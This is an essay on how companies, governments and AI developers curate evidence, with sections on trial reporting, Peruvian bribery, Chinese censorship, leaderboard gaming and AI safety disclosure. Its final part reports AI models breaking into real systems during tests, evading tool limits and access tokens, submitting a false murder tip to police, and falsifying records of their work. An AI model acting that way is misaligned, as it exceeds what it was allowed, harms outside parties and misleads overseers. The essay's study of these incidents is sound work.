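Companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government bodies, after allowing for differences between the trials. The US government did worst, reporting 31% of its trials on time. But overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported if a company had sponsored them.

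The latest official figure is only a little better than the 36% missing in 2019. In April 2026 the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the rule had no results on the registry. It had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) points out that the agency didn't state which years its figure covers, so the comparison is uncertain.

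The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold (2026), two lawyers who advise sponsors, disagree. They write in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* that most lapses they see come from missed deadlines, staff turnover or a sponsor that no longer exists. They have an interest in this charitable explanation, but DeVito and colleagues' results partly support it, since sponsors with many registered trials were far more likely to report results than those with few. A company with a reporting department may forget less often. Overdue company trials with results still missing fit either explanation, because some of those companies may have closed.

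Penalties for noncompliance have been slight. Wicks and Clissold count 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight recipients of notices and no fines. In October, the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

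A fine of $10,000 a day would come to $3.65 million for a year's delay. If one late trial in a thousand led to such a fine, the expected penalty would be $3,650. That is small compared with the sales a company might lose from a bad result, and the actual expected penalty so far seems to have been even lower.

### What still escapes

A company can still name outcomes in the registry and then switch them in the journal article. Sponsors must now submit the protocol and statistical analysis plan with their results, as LexBlog's *Compliance Deadlines for New ClinicalTrials.gov Requirements Explained* (2016) describes, so readers can catch a switch more easily if they compare these documents with the article. Turner and colleagues noted in their follow-up that many journals that claimed to require registration still published trials that investigators had registered late or not at all. The reporting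 duty also excludes phase 1 trials, the earliest stage of human testing.

Compulsory registration doesn't require a company to run any particular trial, just as a duty to disclose evidence doesn't require a prosecutor to order a test. A company can therefore comply fully while avoiding trials that might produce unwelcome results. It can also make a favourable result more likely through its choice of dose, comparison treatment and trial length. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that this may be one reason why industry trials succeed more often than public ones.

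The FDA can fill some gaps by requiring studies after approval. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, reports that hundreds of these studies are behind schedule. RAPS's *Study* (2026), a report from a professional society for regulatory staff, describes research in which companies had completed the required or promised studies for nearly nine in ten drugs and had published most of the results. Both findings can be true because a late study may still get done, but until then doctors prescribe the drug without its results.

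### Companies, journals and authors

Turner and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the 23 missing antidepressant trials the companies never submitted and how many the journals rejected. One of the researchers, Robert Rosenthal, had coined the term "file drawer problem" in 1979 for the tendency to publish positive results and put the rest away. An editor may prefer striking results without caring which drug a doctor prescribes, and a university researcher may drop a null result only because writing it up seems a poor use of time. Doctors then see a filtered sample even though the editor's and researcher's goals don't diverge from their own.

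In France, trial results are often missing from registries even when the sponsor has no product to sell. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that 69% of private-sector trials completed in France in 2021 had results in a registry within three years, compared with 21% of public-sector trials. Missing results are therefore weak evidence of a commercial motive, and the incentive to curate that comes from divergent goals explains only part of what doctors don't see.

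Journals may deserve less blame than they often get, at least for large trials. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* reports that 25 of 35 fertility trials published in four leading medical journals between 2010 and 2025 had a non-significant primary outcome. Such journals therefore do print null results, though these figures don't show how many they reject.

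The recasting of the antidepressant trials is easier to trace to the people who ran them. The company had told the FDA which outcome was the main one, and the paper presented a different one as the main outcome. The authors made that change, though an editor's preference for positive results may have encouraged it.

Journals can separate the two influences by accepting or rejecting a study before anyone knows its result. By late 2021, more than 300 journals offered this option, known as Registered Reports, but the major medical journals have been slow to adopt it. The format removes the editor's reason to prefer positive results and most of the author's, though a company that expects an unfavorable result could still decline to submit the trial.

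## Governments that buy, censor or flood the news

When a drug company hides a trial, the FDA already has the data and can check the company's claims. But a government may control the agency that would check its claims, along with the courts, the police and the broadcasters. If the second claim is right that the incentive to curate evidence grows with power, the governments with the fewest limits on their power should curate the most. Many of them do curate heavily, but some powerful governments also tolerate a surprising amount of criticism.

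### What Montesinos paid

Peru in the 1990s had elections, opposition parties, courts and private media. Alberto Fujimori was president, but his intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, ran much of the government by bribing the people who could have restrained it. He demanded receipts and filmed the meetings, so that nobody he paid could expose him without exposing themselves. McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, used these records to compare what he paid between 1998 and 2000:

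| Whom he paid | Typical bribe per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 for all judges |
| The three largest private television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | Over $3 million for all channels |

Cigarette makers had to influence the news partly through scientists, but Montesinos could buy it directly. He paid the owners of Channel 2 $500,000 a month. In return, they let him review each day's news before it aired and promised to show nothing political without his written approval. He paid one tabloid by the piece, at $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline.

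Montesinos paid more for television than for politicians or judges partly because he needed every channel. In Congress, Fujimori's party held 51 of the 120 seats in 2000, so Montesinos needed only ten of the 69 opposition members for a majority. If one asked for too much, he could try another. On the Supreme Court, he needed only three of the five judges. But a single honest channel could broadcast what the others were hiding. Suppose silence on every channel is worth $10 million a month to him, and silence on all but one is worth nothing. Once he has paid the others, the last owner can ask for almost the whole $10 million, and every owner knows this.

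McMillan and Zoido also argue that more was at stake with television. Citizens can bring down a government only if many act together, and each will act only if he expects others to join him. A broadcast scandal becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it and knows that everyone else does. If Montesinos lost control of television, his control of the courts would therefore be of little use.

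The bribes alone can't show that television was the strongest check on the government. A bribe shows only that the recipient's cooperation was worth at least that much to Montesinos. He may have valued the judges' cooperation at far more than the $250,000 he paid them in total, but been able to pay less because he had many judges to choose from. That total is partly a guess because the payment records for 26 judges are missing. Channel owners were also richer than judges, so small sums would not have tempted them, although their companies were deeply in debt.

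The government's fall is better evidence. Montesinos had left one cable channel, Channel N, unbribed. It had only tens of thousands of subscribers, and he may have thought it harmless. In September 2000, Channel N began repeatedly showing a stolen tape of Montesinos paying a congressman $15,000 to change sides. Activists put up large screens in the streets so people without cable could watch. The bribed channels soon showed the tape too, and Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

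Exposure doesn't always have this effect. Peru's economy had slowed, and an election that many people considered rigged had already brought protesters onto the streets. In Ukraine the same year, an opposition politician released recordings in which President Leonid Kuchma ordered officials to harass his opponents and manipulate votes. Thousands of people demonstrated, but Kuchma stayed in office.

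### Which posts Chinese censors remove

China's government controls the media far more than Fujimori's did, so one might expect it to remove any criticism it can find. King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, tested this by writing 1,200 posts and submitting them to 100 Chinese social media sites. Earlier researchers had studied posts that appeared and then vanished, so they missed posts the sites had blocked before publication.

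Some posts were about events that had drawn crowds or might, such as a village protest over farmland taken for a golf course. Others were about ordinary policy news, such as fines for driving through yellow lights. For each event, some posts supported the government and some criticised it. The researchers randomly assigned the posts to accounts, then checked from computers inside and outside China whether each post appeared and stayed up.

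Writing about one of the four protest-related events raised the chance of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points. Criticising the government made no clear difference. Censors were about as likely to remove posts that supported the government in a protest as posts that supported the protesters.

King and colleagues' explanation is that complaints help the central government find out which local officials are corrupt or incompetent, so that it can replace them before people become angry enough to act. News of a protest, however, helps people gather. The censors are therefore trying to prevent the same coordination that Montesinos feared from television, while keeping complaints as a source of information, which he needed less.

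The automated part of the system works badly. Two thirds of the sites used software that held back some posts for review, apparently by searching for keywords. It was slightly more likely to hold back posts that supported the government than posts that criticised it, probably because both kinds use the same words. Human censors then corrected most of the software's mistakes.

The experiment measured which posts censors prefer to remove, but not how much talk of protest gets past them. In *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017) searched 13.2 billion visible posts from Sina Weibo, a Chinese counterpart of Twitter. They found 382,000 matches for violent conflicts and over 2.5 million for protests. When they checked samples by hand, only about a third to a half of the matching posts were about these events, and censors may have deleted some posts after the data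 were collected. Even so, a great deal of discussion remained. Both results can be true because censors may remove posts about protests more often than other posts and still miss or tolerate many of them.

Tolerating these posts has advantages for the government. Qin and colleagues studied protests and strikes and could predict most of them a day ahead with a simple, cheap method. In May 2013 the authorities in Chengdu saw online calls for a weekend demonstration against a chemical plant. They declared Saturday and Sunday working days and required students to be in school. A few hundred people turned up, compared with more than 10,000 at a similar protest in Kunming on the same day. Posts also helped to predict which politicians would face corruption charges, up to a year before the first legal action.

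But this tolerance can also help protests spread. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024), in *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, found that despite censorship, social media had a sizeable effect on the spread of protests and strikes from one city to another between 2009 and 2017.

### Cheering in place of arguing

When a post is deleted, readers may notice and wonder why. If officials instead publish thousands of cheerful posts, nothing disappears, but the unwelcome post becomes harder to find. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) studied this method using emails leaked from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. The emails contained 43,757 posts written for the government by people posing as ordinary citizens.

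Chinese internet users call these writers the "50-cent party", after a rumour that they earn 50 Chinese cents per post. The emails contain no sign of such payments. Staff at more than 200 government offices wrote nearly all of the posts, probably as part of their normal duties.

In the leaked posts, the writers almost never argued with the government's critics, although journalists and many scholars had assumed they did. About 80% of the posts praised China, its heroes or the Communist Party's history. On the day of one outbreak of riots in the Xinjiang region, the office reported creating hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream" slogan.

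King and colleagues estimated that the government produces about 448 million such posts a year across China:

1. The emails contain 30,215 posts from a single year.
2. The researchers identified 1,031 Weibo accounts in Zhanggong that seemed to exist only for this work, but only 202 of them appear in the emails. Multiplying by 1,031/202 gives about 154,000 posts.
3. That is 0.53 posts for each internet user in Zhanggong. The same rate across Jiangxi gives 10.65 million posts.
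4. Dividing by 14.68 million internet users in Jiangxi gives 0.73 posts each, and applying that to China's 618 million users gives 448 million.

The last two steps are inconsistent because step 3 assumes about 20 million internet users in Jiangxi, while step 4 assumes fewer than 15 million. If the rate stays at 0.53, the national total is about 328 million. Either national total also depends on Zhanggong being typical, which it may not be, because it was part of an early Communist base and takes pride in its revolutionary history.

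To check whether they could recognise these authors elsewhere in China, the researchers sent private messages to suspected authors, asking in a friendly way whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term for such work. Of those who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of known authors from the leak and 19% of a random sample of other users. This supports the method for finding the accounts, but not the national total.

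King and colleagues couldn't measure the posts' effect, so it is unknown whether the posts distract anyone. Their timing suggests that they are meant to, since some of the largest bursts followed riots or an explosion. But others came during national holidays and party meetings, when officials would probably praise the country anyway. An official who has to write something may also choose patriotic slogans because they are easy and safe.

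### Growth figures and night lights

Governments can also publish false evidence. Economic growth figures are tempting to falsify because few citizens can check them and many judge their rulers by them.

Satellites provide a check on official growth figures, because a country's light at night tends to rise with its economic activity and is hard for governments to manipulate. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022), the same increase in light goes with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. The data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and include Freedom House's ratings of political freedom (Becker Friedman Institute summary). Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so a true rate of 2% is reported as 2.7%. After twenty years at those rates, the economy would look about 15% larger than it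 was.

The main difficulty is that light may track growth differently across countries for innocent reasons. A country that grows by building factories may light up more than one that grows through banking. Martinez allowed for many such differences, including economic structure, urbanisation and the quality of statistical offices, and the gap remained. But estimates of manipulation become much smaller when researchers let the relation between light and growth vary by country. The 35% is also an average, so it can't show that any particular government is dishonest.

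The pattern of the gap is harder to explain innocently. An April 2018 draft of the paper found that the gap was larger in years of low growth, before elections and after a country had become too rich to qualify for foreign aid. A government that hopes for aid has a reason to look poor, but only while its country can still qualify. The published paper reports that the gap is also larger where there are fewer constraints on exaggeration. This supports the second claim, since a government with fewer checks risks less by misleading people.

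Martinez's results don't show who is misleading whom. Local officials who want promotion may inflate the figures they send to the capital, misleading the ruler as well.

### When force can replace persuasion

Power affects several parts of the sum from the first section. A ruler has more to lose than most curators, more ways to control the news, and less risk of punishment, all of which increase the incentive to curate. But a ruler with enough soldiers and police may stay in office whatever people believe, which reduces the incentive.

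Suppose that holding office is worth $1 billion a year, and that curating the news makes widespread discontent 20 percentage points less likely. Curating costs $36 million a year, about what Montesinos paid the television channels. The table compares three imaginary rulers, with amounts in millions of dollars. The chance that someone exposes the curating and forces the ruler out is 50% for the first, 3% for the second and zero for the third.

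| Ruler | Chance that discontent removes the ruler | Value of curating | Cost | Expected penalty | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces free courts and a free press | 90% | 180 | 36 | 500 | −356 |
| Must win elections but has bought the courts | 50% | 100 | 36 | 30 | +34 |
| Relies on the police | 2% | 4 | 36 | 0 | −32 |

Only the second ruler gains from curating the evidence. The first would gain the most if nobody found out, but is too likely to be caught. The third could curate safely but has little reason to pay for it.

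In Guriev and Treisman's model in *How Modern Dictators Survive*, citizens want a competent ruler but can't observe competence directly. They judge it from their living standards, state propaganda and what a better-informed elite says in independent media. If they decide the ruler is incompetent, they overthrow him. He can spend money on propaganda, censorship, bribes to keep the elite quiet, or police who can put down a revolt. In later work, Guriev and Treisman argue that propaganda has replaced violence as the main tool of authoritarian control.

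Montesinos used both bribes and violence, but on different people. When a subordinate suggested death threats against Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, Montesinos refused and recalled the trouble that violence had caused Chile's former dictator, Augusto Pinochet. Montesinos's death squads mostly killed peasants and students, perhaps because attacks on prominent people would have caused him more trouble.

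Montesinos eventually used legal coercion against Ivcher, who later said he had turned down a $19 million bribe. In 1997 the government stripped Ivcher of his citizenship. Foreigners could not legally own a television channel, so a compliant judge could hand control to the minority shareholders. Demonstrators protested in Lima, and the US House of Representatives condemned the interference with the press. Montesinos kept paying the other channels.

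Governments can change which of these methods they use. FREE Policy Briefs' *Censorship in Russia* describes how Russians could use many Western platforms until recently, and how the state left much of the blocking to internet providers. The state has since tightened its control. This may be because rulers resort to force when citizens become too hard to persuade.

### Rulers who need to hear bad news

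A ruler who silences the press also loses a way of finding out what officials are doing. Officials have their own reasons to hide failure. *Media Freedom, Bureaucratic Incentives, and the Resource Curse*, an early version of work by Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, points out that a secret service can collude with the officials it is supposed to monitor. Colluding with every journalist and reader is much harder. But a free press can also help citizens organise against the ruler.

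Egorov, Guriev and Sonin (2009) argue in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* that how much media freedom a dictator allows depends partly on natural resources. Oil brings in money even if officials are lazy or corrupt, while most other revenue depends on a working economy and therefore on how well officials govern.

For example, suppose a free press would improve officials' work enough to raise non-oil revenue by 5%, but would also increase the risk of revolt, and the ruler considers that added risk as bad as losing $300 million a year. A ruler who collects $10 billion a year, none of it from oil, would gain $500 million in revenue from a free press and so allows it. If $8 billion of that $10 billion came from oil instead, a free press would add only $100 million, so the ruler would silence it.

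Data on many countries over several years agree with this prediction. Egorov and colleagues found that the media are less free in oil-rich countries, especially those that aren't democracies. They controlled for income, population, the size of government and fixed differences between countries, such as culture or geography.

The correlation doesn't prove that oil-rich rulers censor more because they have less need for information. Oil also makes holding office more valuable and helps pay for censors and police, so these rulers might censor more even if they cared as much about what their officials were doing as other rulers do. The Chinese evidence supports the information argument more directly, because censors there left up the complaints that could help the government monitor its officials.

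This need for information also limits the second claim, because a curator who controls everything others see may end up with worse evidence herself.

### What citizens pass on to each other

Citizens with no other source of news still have some power over a ruler, because they can stop paying attention. Sonin (2025), in *Authoritarian Propaganda and Social Networks*, adapts the prosecutor's problem to a ruler whose citizens choose whether to follow the news and may hear it from each other.

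In the simplest version, two citizens want to support a competent leader and oppose an incompetent one. The leader wants their support either way. Suppose both citizens start out 30% sure the leader is competent. State news always praises a competent leader, and praises an incompetent one with probability β, which Sonin calls the slant.

1. A citizen without news opposes the leader and is right 70% of the time.
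2. A citizen who follows the news is wrong only when it praises an incompetent leader, which happens with probability 0.7β. The news therefore makes him right more often by 0.3 − 0.7β.
3. Following the news takes time or money. If this costs him 0.1, he follows it only if 0.3 − 0.7β is at least 0.1, so the slant can't exceed 29%.
4. If the other citizen also follows the news and passes it on with probability p, he has less reason to follow it himself. He does so only if (1 − p)(0.3 − 0.7β) is at least 0.1.

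With these numbers, the leader's best choices are:

| Chance that news passes between the citizens, p | Who follows the news | Best slant | Average support for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both | 29% | 50% |
| 0.25 | Both | 24% | 47% |
| 0.5 | Both | 14% | 40% |
| 0.75 | One | 29% | 44% |
| 1 | One | 29% | 50% |

The leader does best when the citizens never talk or when they share everything. When they share only partially, each is tempted to wait to hear the news from the other, so the leader has to make it more honest to keep them both interested. This happens even though the citizens pass on only the leader's own news.

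Sonin connects the first row with Hannah Arendt's view that totalitarian leaders could expect complete loyalty only from isolated people. He also finds that in larger networks a ruler may do better to aim propaganda at people on the edges than at those with the most connections, because if a well-connected person follows the news, many others no longer need to.

These results are theoretical and assume that people judge correctly how much biased news is worth to them. Real networks also carry news that the ruler would like to stop, as Qin and colleagues found with protests in China. But in the model, propaganda has a limit even when a ruler has no rivals and faces no penalty.

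The second claim therefore holds for control over broadcasters and the courts that might punish deception, which makes curating more useful to a ruler, but not for the power to make people obey regardless of what they believe, which makes it less useful. Rulers gain most from curating when people can still do them some harm but can't easily find out what they aren't being shown. Peruvians were in that position when Montesinos was paying more than $3 million a month for television, because Fujimori still had an election to win.

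## AI developers and the evidence about their models

No American agency has a record of AI models' test results comparable to the FDA's record of drug trials. Developers run most of the tests on their own models and choose which results to publish. Outside testers see some models early, usually by agreement with the developer. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, grades nine leading developers twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that almost none gets a genuinely independent review of its safety tests, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their outside testers.

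### Where the goals diverge and where they meet

Users want the model that does the job best, while each developer wants them to pick its own model. Regulators want to know whether a model could do serious harm, and an alarming answer may delay a release that the developer has spent heavily on. Rivals would use detailed results to copy methods or learn how far behind they are.

Some alarming results are also good advertising. A model that finds software flaws nobody else has found will worry regulators and impress investors, so a company may lose little by publishing that result. It has less to gain from showing that its model deceives users or ignores instructions, so disclosures of that kind are better evidence of candour.

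Nobody wants an accident, so on this point developers' interests mostly coincide with everyone else's. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) notes that developers can use the information they gather for reports to plan for emergencies and screen customers. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that better documentation of risks can lower a developer's costs as well as improve safety. But each company would benefit from its rivals' reports and be embarrassed by its own. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the developers' industry body, wants incident reporting to be "precisely scoped and tailored to specific impacts and outcomes". A narrow scope avoids useless paperwork, but it also leaves more incidents that companies can choose not to report.

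### Four harmful practices

*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) uses the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to sort the ways an AI company can obstruct knowledge of risks into four types. The AI examples below come from other sources, and some are better established than others.

| Practice | AI example | How well documented |
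|---|---|---|
| Influencing what research gets done | None of the nine developers in the index ran trials of how much its flagship model helps people do dangerous things | The gap is documented, but a wish to avoid the answer is only a possible reason for it |
| Controlling who sees information | Microsoft published no report on the failures of its Bing chatbot in 2023 | Documented |
| Shaping how far people trust evidence | OpenAI paid for a mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, on which it then reported a record score | The payment and its late disclosure are documented, but not any effect on the score |
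| Avoiding acknowledgement of risks | Safety frameworks rarely set numerical thresholds, so a company seldom has to concede that a model crossed one | The vagueness is documented, but the motive is only possible |

Microsoft's chatbot insulted and threatened some of its early users. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), many researchers were dismayed that the company never publicly explained what had gone wrong. Other developers building similar products could have used the explanation.

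The research group Epoch AI built the FrontierMath benchmark with OpenAI's money and gave OpenAI access to most of the problems. Epoch's contract kept it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of OpenAI's o3 model in December 2024, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known who was paying. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and the high scores of later models make it more plausible that o3's result was real. Still, the first readers to see o3's score didn't know that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, so they couldn't take that into account when judging the result.

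Only the first two practices are curation in the strict sense. The other two change how people interpret evidence or what a company admits, but they can make curation easier. For example, a company that has never defined an unacceptable result has less to explain when it leaves out a bad one.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) calls burying internal research perhaps the simplest and least detectable method. Its documented cases come from leaks, including the documents Frances Haugen took from Meta, which described Instagram's effects on teenagers' mental health. The Meta case shows that a technology company can bury research, but the studies were about social media and don't show what AI developers have done with tests of their models. Leaks also reveal little about how common the practice is, since nobody can count the studies that stayed buried.

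### The best of 27

Selection is easier to measure on a public leaderboard. Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, let anyone type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Each model's score depended on its wins and losses and on the strength of its opponents. A model that leads another by 100 points is expected to beat it about 64% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the leaderboard's operators let some companies test several unreleased variants of a model at once and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google had ten. The researchers saw none from academic laboratories.

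Suppose all 27 variants are equally good. Their measured scores will still differ, because each depends on which users happened to vote. The standard error σ is the typical size of this random difference. If the errors are independent and follow the normal distribution, the calculation goes like this:

1. One variant has a 97.72% chance of scoring less than 2σ above its true level.
2. The chance that all 27 do is 0.9772²⁷, or 54%. So there is a 46% chance that at least one scores higher than that.
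3. To get the average score of the best variant, weight every possible score by the chance that it is the highest. With φ for the normal density and Φ for the chance of a lower score, that is

average lead of the best = 27σ ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)²⁶ dx ≈ 2.0σ

Singh and colleagues' own scores had error margins of about 21 points. If these are the usual 95% intervals, σ is about 11 points:

| Equally good variants tested | Average lead of the best, in standard errors | In points, if σ = 11 |
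|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |

Singh and colleagues checked this on the real leaderboard by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine between them. Their simulation gave a much bigger advantage, but they report its size inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and 50 points from twenty in another.

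The leaderboard's operators rejected much of the criticism. They replied that any developer could submit as many models as it liked, so one that submitted fewer was not being treated unfairly, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public couldn't use. They also objected to the simulation, saying it was like calling the record of basketball's best shooter unfair because he comes from the same league as everyone else, when he scores more because he is better.

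The basketball argument applies to real differences between variants but not to luck. If real quality varies as much as the random error, with a spread of 11 points for each, the highest-scoring of 27 variants will on average score about 31 points above the group's average. Half of that lead is real, so users get a better model. The other half is luck and should disappear if the operators then score the released model only on new votes.

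New votes don't help if the model on the leaderboard isn't the one people can use. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, and it ranked second. The version Meta released ranked far lower when the leaderboard's operators added it. The operators said Meta had not followed their policy as they understood it, and they changed the policy.

The researchers disclose that several of them worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They recommended that the operators publish every score permanently and limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. With three equally good variants, the average advantage from luck falls to 0.85σ. Publishing every score helps more, because readers can see how many attempts the winner was chosen from, much as trial registration lets doctors count the trials behind a published result.

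### Two scorecards

The July 2026 safety index grades each developer's safety practices, partly on how much it discloses. Overall scores run from 0 to 4.3:

| Developer | Overall score | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C− | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D |
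| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D− |

The information-sharing grade covers more than openness. Its ten indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A company could disclose everything about its models and still lose marks for not endorsing the statement. The graders also relied mainly on public information and had to assume that official reports were true, so a developer that curates its evidence skilfully might score better than it deserves.

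The other main scorecard, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), covers only transparency. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 40, much lower than the year before, but some of the fall may be due to changes in the index, because the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and added companies they hadn't scored before. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, neither shared any information about its training data or its models' risks.

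The wide range of scores complicates the first claim. These companies sell similar products and all want customers and regulators to think well of them, so if divergent goals alone determined disclosure, they should disclose similar amounts. Stanford HAI concludes that disclosure currently depends mostly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. But the companies' incentives may differ more than their products do. A developer that sells to cautious businesses, or has built its reputation on safety, can lose more by staying silent.

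### What staff may say

Employees could correct a one-sided account, since they know about tests that outsiders never see. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. After journalists reported this, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Two months later, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses and said it was removing them. It told those who had signed that they could disclose having done so.

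The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but found that the company undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Companies have ordinary reasons to want quiet departures, and most of what former employees might complain about has nothing to do with safety, but a general ban on disparagement covers safety concerns too. A secret ban is worse because outsiders may take former employees' silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

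### Incidents that surfaced late

In 2026, developers began to disclose cases in which their models had acted on real computer systems without permission. OpenAI reported a break-in at Hugging Face, whose falsified records came up earlier among the agents that misreport their own work, and in September it disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. Anthropic has published the most detailed series, which makes it possible to trace how each problem came to light:

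| Incident involving Anthropic's models | What brought it to light | First public account |
|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins during security tests | A search of about 141,000 test records, after OpenAI disclosed its own incident | 30 July |
| A fourth break-in, in January 2026 | Preparing records for METR, an outside evaluator | 9 September |
| Unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 security tests of Claude Mythos 5 | The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the tests | 4 August, by the institute |
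| A false murder tip and other actions on real websites | Anthropic's internal review | 9 October |

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search missed a set of records of tests that also had internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. The second search was far more thorough, but a model made by the company did much of the checking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which covers the tests run in Britain, appeared on 23 October, eleven weeks after UK AISI's own report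 and alongside an independent one.

Outsiders played a part in the first three rows and in a separate failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes that failure, drawing on an Anthropic report that corrected an earlier one. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use its models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of finding out, but it might have taken much longer to find out without the tip.

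In the case in the table's last row, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), one page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in its form as someone who might have information. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

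Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts this and similar cases into four groups: exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, getting round a fee or access token, and using shortened web addresses to evade a limit on a tool. It describes the real-world impact as minimal and names none of the organisations affected. The company told the White House and each agency involved, and turned off internet access for its internal tests.

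In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the police called it "unacceptable" that Anthropic had taken two months to find the false tip and tell them about it. Claude submitted the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that. Most of the delay therefore came before the company had anything to withhold. That is still a failure to check, since a company that lets an agent act on real websites can look at what it did.

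Anthropic appears so often in this record partly because it has published so much. A developer with no reported incidents may have had none, may not have searched for them, or may have found some and not reported them. Mistral and DeepSeek have the lowest information-sharing grades in the index, so their shorter public records are weak evidence of how their models behave. Ranking developers by the number of incidents they report would give all of them a reason to stop searching.

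### What three state laws reach

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that makes large developers of the most advanced models disclose some safety information. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

| Duty | Where | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | California, New York | Quietly changing the standard after a bad result | The company writes the standard |
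| Report critical safety incidents | California within 15 days, New York within 72 hours | Withholding a serious incident the company knows about | Incidents it hasn't found, and lesser ones |
| Protect whistleblowers | California | Stopping staff from going to the authorities | Statements to the press |
| Undergo an independent audit every year | Illinois, from 2028 | Showing only the favourable part of the record | Tests that nobody ran |

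Illinois's law is otherwise similar to the other two. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require such audits. Of these duties, an audit is the most similar to the FDA's review of drug trials, because someone outside the company sees the underlying records.

California's law also requires a report with each new model, including a summary of the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks, and it forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks. It overrides contracts that would stop certain safety staff from reporting a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. A clause like OpenAI's old one could therefore no longer keep those employees from going to the state's attorney general, though it might still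 deter them from talking to a journalist.

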